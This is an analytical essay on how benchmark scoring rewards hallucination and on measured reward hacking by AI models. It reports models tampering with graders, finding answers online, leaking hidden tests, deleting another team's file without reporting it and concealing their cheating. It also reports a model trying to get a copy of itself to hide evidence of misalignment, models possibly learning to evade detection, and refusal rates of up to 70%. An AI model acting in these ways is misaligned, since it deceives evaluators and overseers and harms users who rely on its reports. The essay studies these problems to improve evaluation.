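This is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it can expect to lose 0.2 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

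The change can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model declines to answer those 40, and the other always guesses.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

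Under the usual scoring, the model that makes 30 false statements wins by 10 points.

Some human exams have used similar penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. If the tester kept it secret, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses could each score higher, depending on the penalty. With a stated threshold, the best strategy is the same for every model. They also want the penalty in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would do little to discourage guessing if many better-known tests reward it.

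The mathematics is sound, but it only shows which behaviour gets the highest score. Whether the model learns that behaviour depends on how the developer uses the score. A developer could use the benchmark's scoring rule as the reward in RL or choose between checkpoints by their benchmark results, and either would favour guessing. The paper doesn't include an experiment in which changing a benchmark's scoring changed how often a model hallucinated.

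Training can also encourage false confidence without any benchmark. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that many developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on those ratings would learn to sound confident even if every public benchmark penalised errors.

Developers can build models that decline to answer rather than guess, even though popular benchmarks give no credit for declining. Anthropic evidently did so with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When OpenAI tested them in 2025, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time in hallucination tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

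The refusals also made the models much less useful. The proposed penalty would discourage excessive caution too. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that is 90% sure would average 0.6 points by answering and zero by declining.

### Have benchmarks changed their scoring?

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Two months later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* described eight of the most cited tests, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, as still giving no credit for uncertainty.

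Two prominent tests of 2026, FrontierMath and FrontierCode 2.0, also give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Artificial Analysis partly follows the paper's proposal by including AA-Omniscience, which covers hallucination, in its Intelligence Index. A model's tendency to make things up can therefore affect a ranking that developers advertise.

Developers seem able to reduce hallucination without waiting for mainstream benchmarks to change their scoring. GPT-6 Astra hallucinated less than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's internal test, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues' claim that changing the scoring is the only way to solve the problem looks too strong.

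### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

Besides guessing, a model can get a high score by exploiting the test itself instead of trying to answer the question. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks in which they could skip a checking step, work out the answer from stray information near the task, or tamper with the grading functions.

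METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. Evidently they could state what users wanted but did something else anyway, so the behavior wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

Well-known benchmarks have the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online and one in which o3 did. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified could also look up the fixes, as some models did on SWE-bench Pro.

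The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often models cheated in its cyber tests, with 475 runs per model. It counted as cheating any shortcut that the rules banned or that fell outside the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the web for answers, got around the limits of the test environment or attacked systems that weren't the target, and did not mention it afterward.

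With 475 runs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. If the runs repeated a small number of tasks, though, the true uncertainty is larger.

### How much cheating can change a measurement

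METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly cheating can distort a result. METR gave Sol more than 100 software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

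| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the low estimate for Sol, 11.3 hours of work, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while an estimate of 270 hours would be nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Estimates ranged as high as 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

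METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. It also warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

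The natural rule is to count cheating as failure, although Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut had not been there. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Any developer that runs its own tests faces the same choice, and an automatic grader that checks only the final result will count any undetected cheating as success.

METR also concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a July 2026 test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

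### Large differences between models

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, published a comparison in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
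| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest, but Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and publishes the data for each model and environment.

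Gray Swan's definition is broader than cheating on a benchmark. It covers tampering with a scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. That isn't a trick to raise a benchmark score, so Gemini's 62.8% can't be compared with the rates of 8% to 14% in the British cyber tests.

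The models with the highest benchmark scores don't necessarily cheat the most. Gray Swan found low rates of reward hacking in GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the highest-scoring models on other tests. Among Anthropic's models, the rate also fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. These results suggest that a developer can achieve high scores and keep reward hacking low. They don't show that pursuing scores is harmless, because OpenAI and Anthropic can probably afford more safety training as well as more training for ability.

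A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. METR wrote in June that it could become more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour than Sol, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Astra's 0.8% is good news if the model behaves the same way outside tests, which Gray Swan's test can't establish.

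Other evidence on Astra is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was very good at producing output that an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user had asked for something different, and he warned readers about reward hacking. SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. Mowshowitz cites that result but is openly sceptical of how such tests define alignment. His own view rests on users' reports rather than controlled tests, but those reports come from real work, which models are less likely to treat as a test.

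### Training against graders

Reward hacking most likely comes from flaws in the grader used in training, whether or not the task resembles a public benchmark. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a difficult coding task during reinforcement learning. Seven are honest attempts that fail. In the eighth, the model changes the test file so that every test passes, and the grader gives it full marks. Training then reinforces whatever the model did in the eighth attempt. The same thing would happen in a private environment for filing expense reports if its grader could be exploited in a similar way.

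A model may also learn a more general strategy than a single trick. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that develops a representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. OpenAI compares this to a medical system that gave the right answers in training by recognising which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of learning the signs of the disease. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation that studied the problem with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on.

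The consequences may go beyond inflated scores. Faisal describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious forms of misalignment. Anthropic also says that reward hacking in RL gets harder to reduce as models advance, presumably because a more capable model can find loopholes that its designers missed.

Punishing every visible sign of cheating is risky because a model punished for describing a trick might learn to stop describing it but keep using it. METR praised OpenAI for not training against Sol's written reasoning for this reason. Repairing the grader is safer because it removes the reward for the trick.

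So public benchmarks are probably at most an indirect cause. A developer that buys thousands of automatically graded tasks because they look like SWE-bench also gets any faults in their graders. But it would buy many of the same tasks anyway if it wanted to sell a coding assistant.

### The case for having a target

Developers need a target, and a good benchmark can be a better one than a manager's impression of whether the model has improved. If Lambert is right that raising scores is easier than creating meaningful tests, a researcher who designs a good test has done the harder part for every developer that uses it.

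Developers that trained models to do well on SWE-bench, for example, were also working on bug fixing, a skill customers want. But the benchmark's tests also passed many fixes that maintainers would have rejected, a problem FrontierCode is meant to correct. Developers that pursue high scores on FrontierCode will have to train models to write readable code that follows a project's conventions, provided the automatic judge recognises such code.

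Tests can also help remove unwanted behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single test could stop models from beginning too many answers with "Certainly", because avoiding the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. Hallucination is harder to fix this way, since a model that stops guessing loses points on many other tests. A new benchmark is therefore most useful where existing ones don't reward the behaviour it penalises.

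Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that public comparisons will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A company with a rate of 50% or 60% now has a public reason to lower it. But a developer could also build copies of Gray Swan's 11 environments and train its model to behave well in them. That could hide dangerous behaviour from the people who rely on the result, whereas doing the same for a test of ability would exaggerate how useful the model is.

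When he interviewed Sutskever, Patel suggested two ways to deal with narrow training. Developers could keep adding environments until they cover good judgement as well as programming contests, or they could look for training methods that let a model apply what it learns in one environment to others. Until such methods work well, a model trained towards a programming contest may get little better at maintaining a company's code, so the choice of benchmark matters a great deal.
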